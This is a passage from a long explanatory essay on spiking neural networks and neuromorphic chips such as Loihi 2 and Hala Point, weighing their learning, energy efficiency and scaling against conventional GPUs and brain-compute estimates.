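| Rostami and colleagues | spoken commands | 120 | SpiNNaker2 prototype |
| Hajizada and colleagues | 40 objects | 300 | Loihi 2 |

The Loihi 2 network has 384,000 changeable synapses. Hala Point, which uses the same chip, has room for about 330,000 times as many. The network's design would be hard to scale to that size because every prototype neuron must be able to silence every other one, so ten times as many neurons would need 100 times as many of these connections. Hajizada and colleagues propose avoiding this by routing the signals through a central neuron. The chip also reads every changeable synapse whenever it learns, even if only one neuron's weights will change.

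Diehl and Cook's digit network is the clearest evidence of improvement with size. Its error rate fell from 17.1% with 100 neurons to 5.0% with 6,400, and the last two fourfold increases in size each removed nearly 40% of the remaining errors. However, the larger networks also trained for longer. Adding templates works for ten digits, but the number needed would grow enormously for scenes that combine many objects.

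The gains from e-prop were smaller. In Rostami and colleagues' simulations, increasing the network from 40 to 360 neurons, with the same inputs, raised accuracy on spoken commands from 88.7% to 92.4%. The largest network had about 26 times as many weights as the smallest, and most of the gain came by 120 neurons. The task may be too easy for a larger network to help much. Either way, these results fall far short of establishing a scaling law like the one for spiking language models, which researchers trained with surrogate gradients.

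Very large spiking machines could at least make the missing experiment practical. At the speed Intel gives for a full Hala Point, simulating one year of experience would take about 18 days, while the Fudan brain model would need decades. Learning would slow Hala Point down, but probably not enough to make the experiment impractical.

Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues have prepared the software for such a test on conventional supercomputers. Their version of e-prop updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. If neurons fire three times per second, a spike arrives about once in 3,000 simulation steps, so the program can skip most of the work. They showed that it still learns to recognize digits, then timed it on networks of up to 2 million neurons, each with 10,000 changeable connections from other neurons. In these large runs, the neurons ignored their input and fired at random to keep the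 workload steady, so the runs measured speed and couldn't show whether a larger network learns better.

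## Does spiking hardware save enough energy to matter?

A spiking machine that never learned like an animal could still advance general intelligence by using less energy for computation. If its chips needed a tenth of the energy, a developer with a fixed power supply could run ten times as many copies of a model, or train a new one with ten times the computation. A robot could carry a model that now needs a data centre. These gains depend on spiking chips saving that much energy on the work AI does, and on energy being what limits AI.

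The best measurement so far for a language model shows an energy saving of a little under half, using a small model that serves one user. Savings on small sensor tasks can be far larger. Data centres train and run leading models in large batches, and conventional chips are usually more energy-efficient for that kind of work.

### Counting operations

Most claims that spikes save energy start from a simple calculation. For a unit with N inputs, a conventional chip performs N multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition, while a spiking chip performs one addition per spike:

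conventional energy = N × E_mult-add

spiking energy = N × r × T × E_add

Here r is the share of inputs that fire in one time step and T is the number of steps, so r × T is the average number of spikes per connection for each answer. The spiking unit uses less energy as long as r × T is below E_mult-add / E_add.

The usual energy values come from the engineer Mark Horowitz, who published them in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv, 2016) reprints them. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and adding them takes 0.9, so a multiply-add takes 4.6. The break-even point is 4.6 / 0.9, or 5.1 spikes per connection. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) list several papers that use this ratio to calculate the energy use of spiking networks for motion detection.

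In the earlier example, a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units, and 20 inputs fire per step. The conventional layer performs a million multiply-adds and uses 4.6 microjoules. Over 10 steps, the spiking layer performs 200,000 additions and uses 0.18 microjoules, about 26 times less. Over 50 steps it uses 0.9 microjoules, which is still less than the conventional layer uses.

### Adding the cost of memory

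That comparison favors spiking networks, because engineers commonly run conventional networks with 8-bit numbers. Horowitz's figures for 8-bit integers are 0.2 picojoules for a multiplication and 0.03 for an addition. If both networks use them, the break-even point actually rises to 7.7 spikes per connection. But the arithmetic then uses so little energy that fetching the weights takes more.

Reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory takes about 10 picojoules, or 1.25 for each 8-bit weight. A spiking chip uses this energy every time a spike crosses a connection. A conventional chip uses it once per connection, or less if it can apply the same weight to many inputs before fetching the next. Norman Jouppi of Google explains how Google's AI chips do this in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). A grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units passes numbers from neighbour to neighbour, so each fetched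 number is used in more than 100 calculations.

| What the calculation includes | Conventional (picojoules per connection) | Spiking (picojoules per spike on a connection) | Break-even (spikes per connection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.03 | 7.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with a fetch for every use of a weight | 1.48 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the conventional chip uses each fetched weight 100 times | 0.24 | 1.28 | 0.19 |

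In the last case, the 26-fold saving disappears, although the network and its spikes are the same. The two versions of the example layer use about the same energy after 10 steps, and the spiking one uses five times as much after 50 steps.

Memory matters even more to energy use in newer chips. From 45-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips, the energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.6 on average, but for on-chip memory it fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, according to Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

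### What fuller comparisons found

A complete account must also include the energy used to read and rewrite the neuron's potential and to deliver each spike. In *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware*, Davidson and Furber (2021) used measurements from the design of SpiNNaker2 and found that a spiking network saves energy only if it uses fewer than 1.72 spikes to send each value. They work at Manchester, where Furber's group built the first SpiNNaker, so they had no reason to favour conventional chips. Their limit leaves out the energy used to fetch the weight for each connection, and including it would lower the limit to about 1.4.

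*Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* (Dampfhoffer et al., 2022) found that a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one only below a limit of between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per connection, depending on how well the conventional chip reuses data and skips zeros. *Sustainable AI* (2025) found a limit of about 0.4 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and a lower one against an optimized conventional design. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) found that savings estimated from operation counts are much larger than those that remain after including the hardware's overheads.

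The most detailed of these studies, *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024), compared each spiking network with a conventional "twin" that has the same layout and weights and can represent the same number of activation levels. The twin of a network with 15 time steps, for example, uses 4-bit numbers. With five time steps, the spiking network saved energy only when fewer than 5.7% of inputs fired in each step, or 0.29 spikes per connection over all five steps. This limit depends on the hardware. Raising or lowering the assumed energy for moving data by half shifted it to between 3.4% and 10.8%.

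They then measured how often neurons fire in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a spiking network with three time steps used 1% less energy than its twin, but both classified only about 82% of the images correctly. With seven time steps, both reached 93%, but the spiking network used 2.2 times as much energy as its twin.

Language models did worse. A spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 15 time steps used 3.8 times as much energy as its non-spiking twin. In a smaller language model, also with 15 time steps, about 30% of neurons fired in each step. At rates like that, sending an addressed packet for every spike takes more energy than sending one bit at every time step, spike or no spike. With one bit per step, the spiking model sends 15 bits for every 4 its twin sends, a ratio of 3.75, which is close to the energy ratio of 3.8.

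These results depend heavily on how much energy it takes to deliver a spike. Yan and colleagues assumed 3 picojoules per bit for scattered packets, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 for a steady stream of data. With these values, the spiking network used less energy in one of 12 image tests. When they set the two values equal, it used less in all 12. A chip that routes spikes with much less energy could therefore change the outcome.

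A better code could also make spiking hardware more energy-efficient. When Yan and colleagues let each neuron fire at most once and used the time of the spike to represent the number, spiking used less energy in 7 of the 12 tests. Davidson and Furber had earlier recommended codes in which each spike carries more information. The energy case for spikes is therefore stronger when their timing matters, as it does in Maass's theorems, than when a chip only counts them.

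### Estimated savings for spiking language models

*Spike-driven Large Language Model* reaches the opposite conclusion about language, estimating that its converted models use up to 13 times less energy than conventional models with 4-bit numbers. The studies disagree mostly because they count different things, and this estimate is based on the number of operations.

The paper's signed spikes help, but they still average 1.78 spikes per activation, which is above every limit in the fuller comparisons. The paper also sets small activations to zero, which can lower the firing rate to about 0.1 per step, or 0.8 spikes over eight steps. That might use less energy than a conventional chip that fetches a weight each time it is used, but not less than one that reuses its weights well.

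The savings published for the SpikingBrain models are also estimates, since the circuit for the second model exists only in simulation. They can guide chip designers, but a simulated circuit leaves out much of the energy a working machine uses on idle chips and on communication between chips.

### A language model on Loihi 2

The best measurements come from *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model with 370 million parameters. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. Like SpikeGPT, the model keeps a running summary of the text. Each of its 24 blocks ran on its own Loihi 2 chip.

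They compared it with conventional models of 400 and 500 million parameters on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices, and with models of 370 million parameters on an H100, a large data-centre GPU. All the models served one user at a time. The table gives the best result on each device across the models and text lengths tried.

| | Loihi 2 (24 chips) | Jetson | H100 |
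|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: tokens per second | 41.5 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Writing: millijoules per token | 405 | 719 | 5,500 |
| Reading a prompt: tokens per second | 6,632 | 3,861 | 84,600 |
| Reading a prompt: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 was 2.7 times as fast as the Jetson and used 44% less energy per token. It drew more power, about 17 watts to the Jetson's 11, but used less energy because it finished sooner. Its speed and energy use per token also stayed the same regardless of text length, while the Jetson became slower and less efficient on the longest texts.

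The H100 used energy inefficiently when generating text because a small model with one user leaves most of the chip idle while it still draws power. When reading a long prompt, it could process thousands of tokens together and use each weight on all of them, and its energy per token fell to a quarter of Loihi 2's. Data centres get a similar benefit when they generate answers for many users at once, so the H100's figures for reading are a better guide to large AI services than its figures for generating text.

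Later papers have quoted larger savings. *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, for example, cites a tenfold saving from an earlier paper on the same kind of language model. The closest figure to that in Abreu and colleagues' paper is an extrapolation from a single chip, which predicted that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token. The actual 24-chip system used almost seven times as much. The researchers expect to close much of the gap by optimizing the system, but it shows how far off an estimate can be even when a team bases it on its own hardware.

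The comparison with the Jetson also favoured Loihi 2. The conventional models used 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit versions would probably have removed much of the Jetson's disadvantage. The Loihi 2 figures leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. The Jetson also ran a more accurate model. On six standard tests, where guessing would get about 33%, its 500-million-parameter model averaged 51.1%, while the original version of the Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6%.

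The result is still an engineering success, but the energy savings come more from simple weights, memory beside the processors and a suitable network design than from spikes.

### Hala Point's 15 trillion operations per watt

Intel (2024) reports that Hala Point reaches 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. This figure comes from the random-noise test in which engineers removed nine in ten connections and only about one unit in ten was active at a time. The machine therefore needed to perform roughly 1% of the operations in a full network.

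The headline figure almost certainly includes the 99% of operations that the machine skips. Intel gives a top speed of 20,000 trillion operations per second, but says in the same announcement that the machine can process 380 trillion synapses per second. The first number is more than 50 times the second, which makes sense only if skipped operations are counted. At 1% activity, the machine actually performs about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt.

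Nvidia's B200 GPU performs up to 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and can draw 1,200 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. At that peak rate, which ordinary workloads seldom reach, the chip actually performs 3.75 trillion operations per second for each watt. On a network as sparse as Intel's, most of the GPU's operations would be unnecessary, and Hala Point would be about four times as efficient. The GPU would be about 25 times as efficient as Hala Point on a dense network, and the two would break even when about 4% of the operations are necessary.

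The newer B300 reaches 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1,400 watts, or 10.7 trillion per watt. For models that still work well with 4-bit numbers, this lowers the break-even point to about 1.4%. Hala Point's advantage therefore depends on whether anyone can build useful, extremely sparse networks. Intel's test didn't show this because it used noise instead of a task.

Neuromorphic chips do better on small tasks in which little happens most of the time. Intel says Loihi systems have used up to 100 times less energy than conventional processors on some small tasks and optimization problems. Speck, a chip for cameras that record only changes in brightness, typically uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on vision tasks. These savings could greatly benefit devices such as doorbells and hearing aids, which don't need general intelligence.

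### Memory, traffic and software

Neuromorphic chips save energy by keeping all the weights on the chip, where space is scarce. Counting the layers left out of the test, the 370-million-parameter model would fill 31 Loihi 2 chips, which is about 12 million parameters per chip. At that density, all of Hala Point would hold about 14 billion. Intel's nominal figure of 128 billion synapses is about nine times as high, and packing the model more tightly onto the chips might close some of the gap. A single B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for 288 billion 8-bit weights, though it has to fetch them from outside the processor.

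Spreading a model over more chips means more data has to move between them. Hala Point can move 3,500 trillion bytes per second between cores inside its chips, but only 5 trillion between chips. In the Loihi 2 experiment, going from one chip to 24 made writing text 1.7 times slower and reading it 2.1 times slower. The slowdown levelled off after about five chips, because each block of the model sends its results only to the next one.

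Wider layers are harder to spread out. Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, work out why:

1. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights between two layers, so each layer needs four times as many cores to hold them.
2. Each layer also has twice as many neurons sending messages.
3. Nearly every message has to reach every core of the next layer, so the total traffic grows eightfold.

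Yik and colleagues also tested three real chips, including Loihi 2 and Speck, and found that fetching weights usually limited speed. But message traffic limited some networks and updating the neurons limited others, so a change that helps one network may not help another. Uneven work also slows the chips, because all the cores wait for the slowest one before starting the next time step. If one core has four times the average load, the machine runs at about a quarter of its potential speed. A network's average sparsity can therefore be a poor guide to its performance. By training for sparsity and dividing the work better, they cut energy use by a factor of up to 3.4 compared with earlier hand-tuned versions, so there is still room for improvement on existing chips.

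Such tuning takes skilled labour, partly because the software is immature. One routine step in a language model divides a layer's values by their overall size. On a GPU, a programmer can call a ready-made function for this. On Loihi 2, a neuron can access only its own state, so Abreu and colleagues had to add special neurons that collect a total from the whole layer. The chip also works with whole numbers, so they wrote their own square root routine, which takes a starting guess from a table of 24 and refines it five times.

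### Conventional chips can use the same savings

Neuromorphic engineers are also competing with conventional chips that keep getting faster. In its 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA said that a single GPU had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years. It attributed a factor of about 16 to simpler, less precise number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which means skipping zeros. Low precision and sparsity are two of the savings that spiking chips offer, and together they account for about a 32-fold gain on GPUs.

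Networks without spikes can avoid multiplication too. In 2016, Hubara and colleagues trained image-recognition networks whose weights and activations were all −1 or 1, and expected them to use about a hundredth of the energy of ordinary ones. In this respect a spiking network is close to a low-precision conventional one. *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* treats extra time steps in a spiking network as the counterpart of extra bits per activation in a conventional one, and proposes comparing the two by the bits they use.

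Sparsity may even help conventional networks more than spiking ones. Narduzzi (2025) removed 80% of the weights from networks that recognize spoken words, without losing accuracy. The number of operations fell by a factor of up to 8.9 in conventional recurrent networks and 3.6 in spiking ones.

GPUs still handle irregular sparsity, in which the zeros can be anywhere, poorly. Their factor of 2 comes from a fixed pattern that leaves at most two nonzero weights in each group of four. Neuromorphic chips can skip any silent unit, which is their most durable advantage. But skipping silent units doesn't require spikes, which is why Sparxity is designing its next chip for sparse conventional models. Dampfhoffer and colleagues also favour a hybrid, with spikes in the layers that are mostly silent and conventional processing in the rest.

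### How much energy limits AI

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI. A B300 running at full power for a year uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 1,000 dollars at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and may be obsolete within five years. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled the electricity bill, free power would lower the total cost only modestly. A neuromorphic chip would also have to be cheap to make for the amount of work it does, and a design that needs 31 chips for a very small language model does not yet meet that requirement.

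Energy savings matter more when a developer can't get enough power. New power plants and grid connections often take years, so a company that has money and chips may still have to wait. At a site limited to one gigawatt, chips that did the same work with half the energy would let the company run twice as much. But companies would need those savings in large-scale training and in serving many users, where conventional chips are most efficient because they reuse weights. None of the Loihi 2 measurements involved training a language model.

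Intel hopes for language models that learn continuously, and suggests they could save gigawatt-hours of retraining energy. A one-gigawatt data centre uses a gigawatt-hour every hour, so these models would have to save a great many gigawatt-hours to affect the pace of AI progress.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture modelled on the human brain (Peddie, 2026, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). The design might be neuromorphic, but Tan has not committed to that. His benchmark is the brain's power use of 20 watts. AI racks draw thousands of times more.

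Matching the brain's 20 watts is less daunting than it sounds, because a rack serves many people at once. A rack that draws 100,000 watts uses as much power as 5,000 brains, but if it is answering 5,000 people, it uses 20 watts for each. On Tan's schedule, Intel's new architecture would arrive between about 2036 and 2041. If conventional chips improved over the next ten years even a tenth as much as NVIDIA says they did in the decade to 2023, that architecture would have to compete with GPUs 100 times as fast as today's.

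## Is scale alone enough?

Cheaper spiking hardware would matter far more if a network became intelligent simply by being large enough. Few builders say outright that it would, but their comparisons with owls and macaques encourage the idea. Written out, the argument from scale is short:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. A human brain is a network of about 86 billion spiking neurons.
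3. Therefore, a machine with 86 billion spiking neurons could be generally intelligent.

Much depends on what "could" means. It may mean only that some setting of the machine's connections would make it intelligent. That is plausible to anyone who thinks a computer can do whatever a brain does, but it gives an engineer no way to find the setting. It may also mean that building the machine is most of the work needed to make it intelligent, which assumes that the right connections are easy to supply once there are enough neurons. The human-sized simulations are evidence against that assumption, because they performed no task on their own.

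The number of neurons is also a poor measure of what a brain can do. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as in a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet a few people born without one have lived fairly ordinary lives, with clumsy movement and slurred speech. Counting only neurons in the cortex doesn't solve the problem, because another 2014 study found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice the human number.

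### Where the connections come from

A human brain has about 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated that specifying one synapse's target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. Specifying the targets of all 10^14 synapses therefore takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, not counting the synapses' strengths.

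The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or less than a gigabyte. Even if every letter described wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. A small enough animal doesn't have this problem. For example, a complete list of targets for the roughly 7,000 synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans* would fit in about 7 kilobytes.

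Zador concludes that the genome of a large animal contains rules for wiring a brain. A short rule can specify a network of any size. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a trillion neurons, although he adds that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting. The builders of the human-sized simulations also used short rules, but these were not the rules that make a brain work.

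Good rules can produce a lot of behaviour before any learning. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs its own species' burrow. Other abilities are only partly inborn. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a memory region, start to respond to particular places, forming a map of the surroundings. The tendency to form this map is innate, but each rat has to learn what the map contains.

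Learning in a conventional network covers two processes that are separate in biology. Evolution selected the wiring rules over hundreds of millions of years, across what Zador estimates were quadrillions of animals. Each animal then adjusts its synapses during its life. Anyone who builds a machine with random initial connections has to replace both processes.

Experience alone is unlikely to provide that much information. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so specifying 3.7 × 10^15 bits in that time would mean absorbing 3.7 million useful bits every second. Each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, but most of that repeats what the eye saw a moment earlier. A brain probably doesn't need all its wiring to be exact, since many neurons could connect to different neurons without much effect. Specifying the wiring that matters may therefore take far less than 460 terabytes,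 though nobody knows how much less.

The most hopeful reading of the genome comparison is that if less than a gigabyte of rules, plus a childhood, is enough to produce a person, a fairly short program might be enough to start an intelligent machine. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), from Zador's laboratory, tested the idea on conventional networks by compressing their trained weights into a much smaller set of rules. Before any further training, some networks rebuilt from these rules performed nearly as well as the fully trained originals. But the researchers had to train the originals to find the rules, and for a human brain nobody has either the rules or a trained original to derive them from.

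### How much computing power a brain has

A machine also has to be fast enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. One method scales up from artificial systems that imitate a known part of the brain, such as the retina. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's own mechanisms, which run roughly as follows:

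1. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. The average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations.
4. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what a brain can do, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He is a philosopher by training and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. His estimates are for a computer running the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

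The largest spiking machines fall within this range, but the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is far above it. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Computer | Operations per second | What counts as an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 | floating-point arithmetic |
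| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | up to 6 × 10^13 | adding one weight when a spike arrives |
| DeepSouth (planned) | 2.3 × 10^14 | one synaptic operation |
| Hala Point | 3.8 × 10^14 | processing one synapse |
| Hala Point, headline figure | 2 × 10^16 | 8-bit arithmetic, probably including skipped operations |
| One Nvidia H100 | about 10^15 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| Fugaku | 4 × 10^17 | floating-point arithmetic |
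| Colossus 2 | about 1.5 × 10^21 | 16-bit arithmetic |

The units differ, so the table is good only for rough comparisons. Such comparisons can be very loose. For example, Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* describes DeepSouth's speed as rivalling the brain's, but gives the brain's speed as a billion billion operations per second, more than 4,000 times DeepSouth's figure.

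By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single Nvidia H100 chip, launched in 2022, is already as fast as a brain, but what it can do depends entirely on the model it runs. It also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, while storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes.

Hala Point has a similar imbalance. It can process each of its 128 billion synapses about 3,000 times per second, whereas an average synapse in the brain handles about one spike per second or fewer. At nominal capacity, storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would together draw about 2 megawatts, very little by the standards of AI data centres. A company could therefore build a spiking machine with as many synapses as a brain if it had a good reason to, but it would still need to know how to set the synapses.

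Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to match what a brain can do, which may be far less than the computation needed to simulate its biology. Fugaku is faster than the top of his range for a human brain, yet the detailed simulation of a mouse cortex used most of the machine.

### Why scale worked for language models

The best reason to expect something from size is that it has already worked once. Conventional language models improved enormously as they grew, and they did so predictably enough for researchers to fit a scaling law:

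L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since no one can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the extra error from too small a model, and the last term is the extra error from too little text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28, with errors in nats.

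These values give the following predictions:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.39 |
| 70 billion | 5 billion | 2.56 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on little text does worse than one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 times as much text. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, enlarging the model can't bring the error below 1.85, but increasing both its size and the amount of text tenfold can.

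The formula applies only to networks that have a training objective, data and an optimiser. L has no meaning without a task that the network can get wrong, and D measures the data. The constants describe networks already trained by gradient descent, and a worse optimiser would give worse constants or no steady improvement. Before training, a network that chooses among 50,000 tokens gives each about the same probability, so its error is about 10.8 nats whether it has a million parameters or a trillion.

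IBM's simulation of 530 billion neurons had no training objective, data or optimiser, so the success of language models is no evidence that making it larger would have helped. Spiking language models trained with surrogate gradients have all three, which is why researchers could measure a scaling law for them, but nobody has yet found one for local learning rules.

Predicting text was also a lucky choice of objective. A model has to do a sum to predict its answer, and working out who committed the crime helps it predict the end of a detective story. The objective rewards many different skills, and the internet supplies trillions of examples. A spiking machine could train on text too, but its builders would be taking the same approach as conventional AI. Those who want it to learn like an animal need another objective that is equally productive, and they have not agreed on one.

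Even for conventional AI, "scale" means more than the size of the network. Epoch AI describes recent progress as "dominated by scale" but includes computing power, electricity and data in the term. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes this progress to training on large datasets, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents.

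Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

### Training a leading model on Hala Point

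Today's spiking machines are far from being able to do this kind of training. At its headline speed of 2 × 10^16 operations per second, Hala Point would need about 160 years to perform 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI, the first model to pass that amount in training was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Training runs have since grown. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take Hala Point about 790 years. Larger runs have probably happened since, as the computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020 and developers now publish little about training. Epoch AI also estimates that a run longer than about nine months makes little sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would do better.

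The figure of 790 years is probably too low, because Hala Point's headline speed seems to include operations that the machine skips. Intel says the machine processes 380 trillion synapses per second. If it performs one multiplication and one addition for each, training Grok 4 would take about 21,000 years. Hala Point also lacks the memory for a model of that size, and Intel did not design it for gradient descent.

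In another respect the comparison is unfair, because it sets a machine the size of a microwave oven against a data centre. About 76,000 Hala Points could do the same work in 100 days if the connections between them were fast enough. The expense would be hard to justify, but it is physically possible.

Advocates of spiking machines can also reply, more convincingly, that a brain learns with far less computation. At 10^15 operations per second, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, or 500 times fewer than the training run for Grok 4. The 780 Hala Points needed to store a brain's synapses could perform that many in about three weeks. Carlsmith's range is wide enough that these estimates could be 100 times too high or too low. Even so, they suggest that existing hardware could support human-level learning if someone found a method as efficient as the brain's. That method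 is still missing, and a child also starts with wiring shaped by evolution.

### The case for building large machines anyway

Defenders of scale can point out that some abilities of conventional networks appeared only when the networks were large. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right about half the time, while the version with 175 billion almost never failed. Nobody had trained either version specifically to add. A researcher who had studied only the smallest versions would have had little reason to expect larger ones to do arithmetic.

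Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit then looks like a sudden new ability. But a model that can add is still more useful than one that can't, so size can bring abilities that a small test would miss.

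Something similar might happen in very large spiking networks that learn. Markus Diesmann's remark that large networks do qualitatively different things was about patterns of activity. No one has yet shown a cognitive ability that appears in a spiking network only above a certain size, but no one has tested a learning spiking network with billions of neurons either.

Defenders draw a second argument from the history of conventional AI. Zador notes that modern networks are very similar to those of three decades earlier, and credits much of the progress to faster computers and larger datasets. Anyone who judged the early networks by their performance on 1990 computers would have badly underestimated them. Similarly, a local learning rule that looks mediocre in 2,000 neurons might do much better in 2 billion, and researchers would need a large machine to find out.

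That is a good argument for experiments, although the first ones don't need a billion neurons. DeepMind's researchers fitted their scaling law mostly to small models, then used it to plan one with 70 billion parameters. Researchers could train spiking networks of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million neurons with the same local learning rule on the same hard task. If errors fell steadily as the networks grew, the case for building larger ones would be strong. If errors levelled off at 10,000 neurons, a machine with a billion would be unlikely to help.

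### The bitter lesson

Both sides of this debate can appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human strategy. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers kept putting their own understanding into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress.

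Language is an even clearer case. Early researchers thought they would have to give a machine the meanings of words. Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that it works much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let the system acquire that knowledge itself (quoted in a book excerpt by Robert Wright, Fortune, 2026).

A builder of spiking machines might take this as encouragement to build the largest possible network and give it a general learning rule. A critic might answer that spikes, cortical layers and brain regions are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against. On this view, an engineer who copies them repeats the chess programmers' mistake by building in knowledge of neuroscience, as they built in knowledge of chess strategy.

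The critic has the better reading, at least for now. Sutton recommended search and learning because their results improve with more computation. A large machine helps such a method but can't replace it. Gradient descent has repeatedly produced better results with more computation, including in spiking language models, whereas local learning rules have done so only on small problems.

Still, the lesson doesn't rule out ideas from biology. Convolutional networks had a structure inspired by the visual cortex, and for years they beat networks without it. Zador, who wants AI to adopt more of the brain's built-in structure, can even claim support from Sutton, because that structure was found by evolution, a general search on a vast scale, and not designed by researchers. But engineers who copy it have to guess which parts matter.

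### What AI has achieved without spikes

Conventional AI shows which abilities don't require spikes, and by late 2026 these covered a great deal of what people mean by intelligence.

Mathematics is the most striking example. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written to challenge professional mathematicians. Todd reports that the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier, from OpenAI's own testing. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median guess was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

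Models have also become better at long tasks. By April 2026, the best could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. Most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year.

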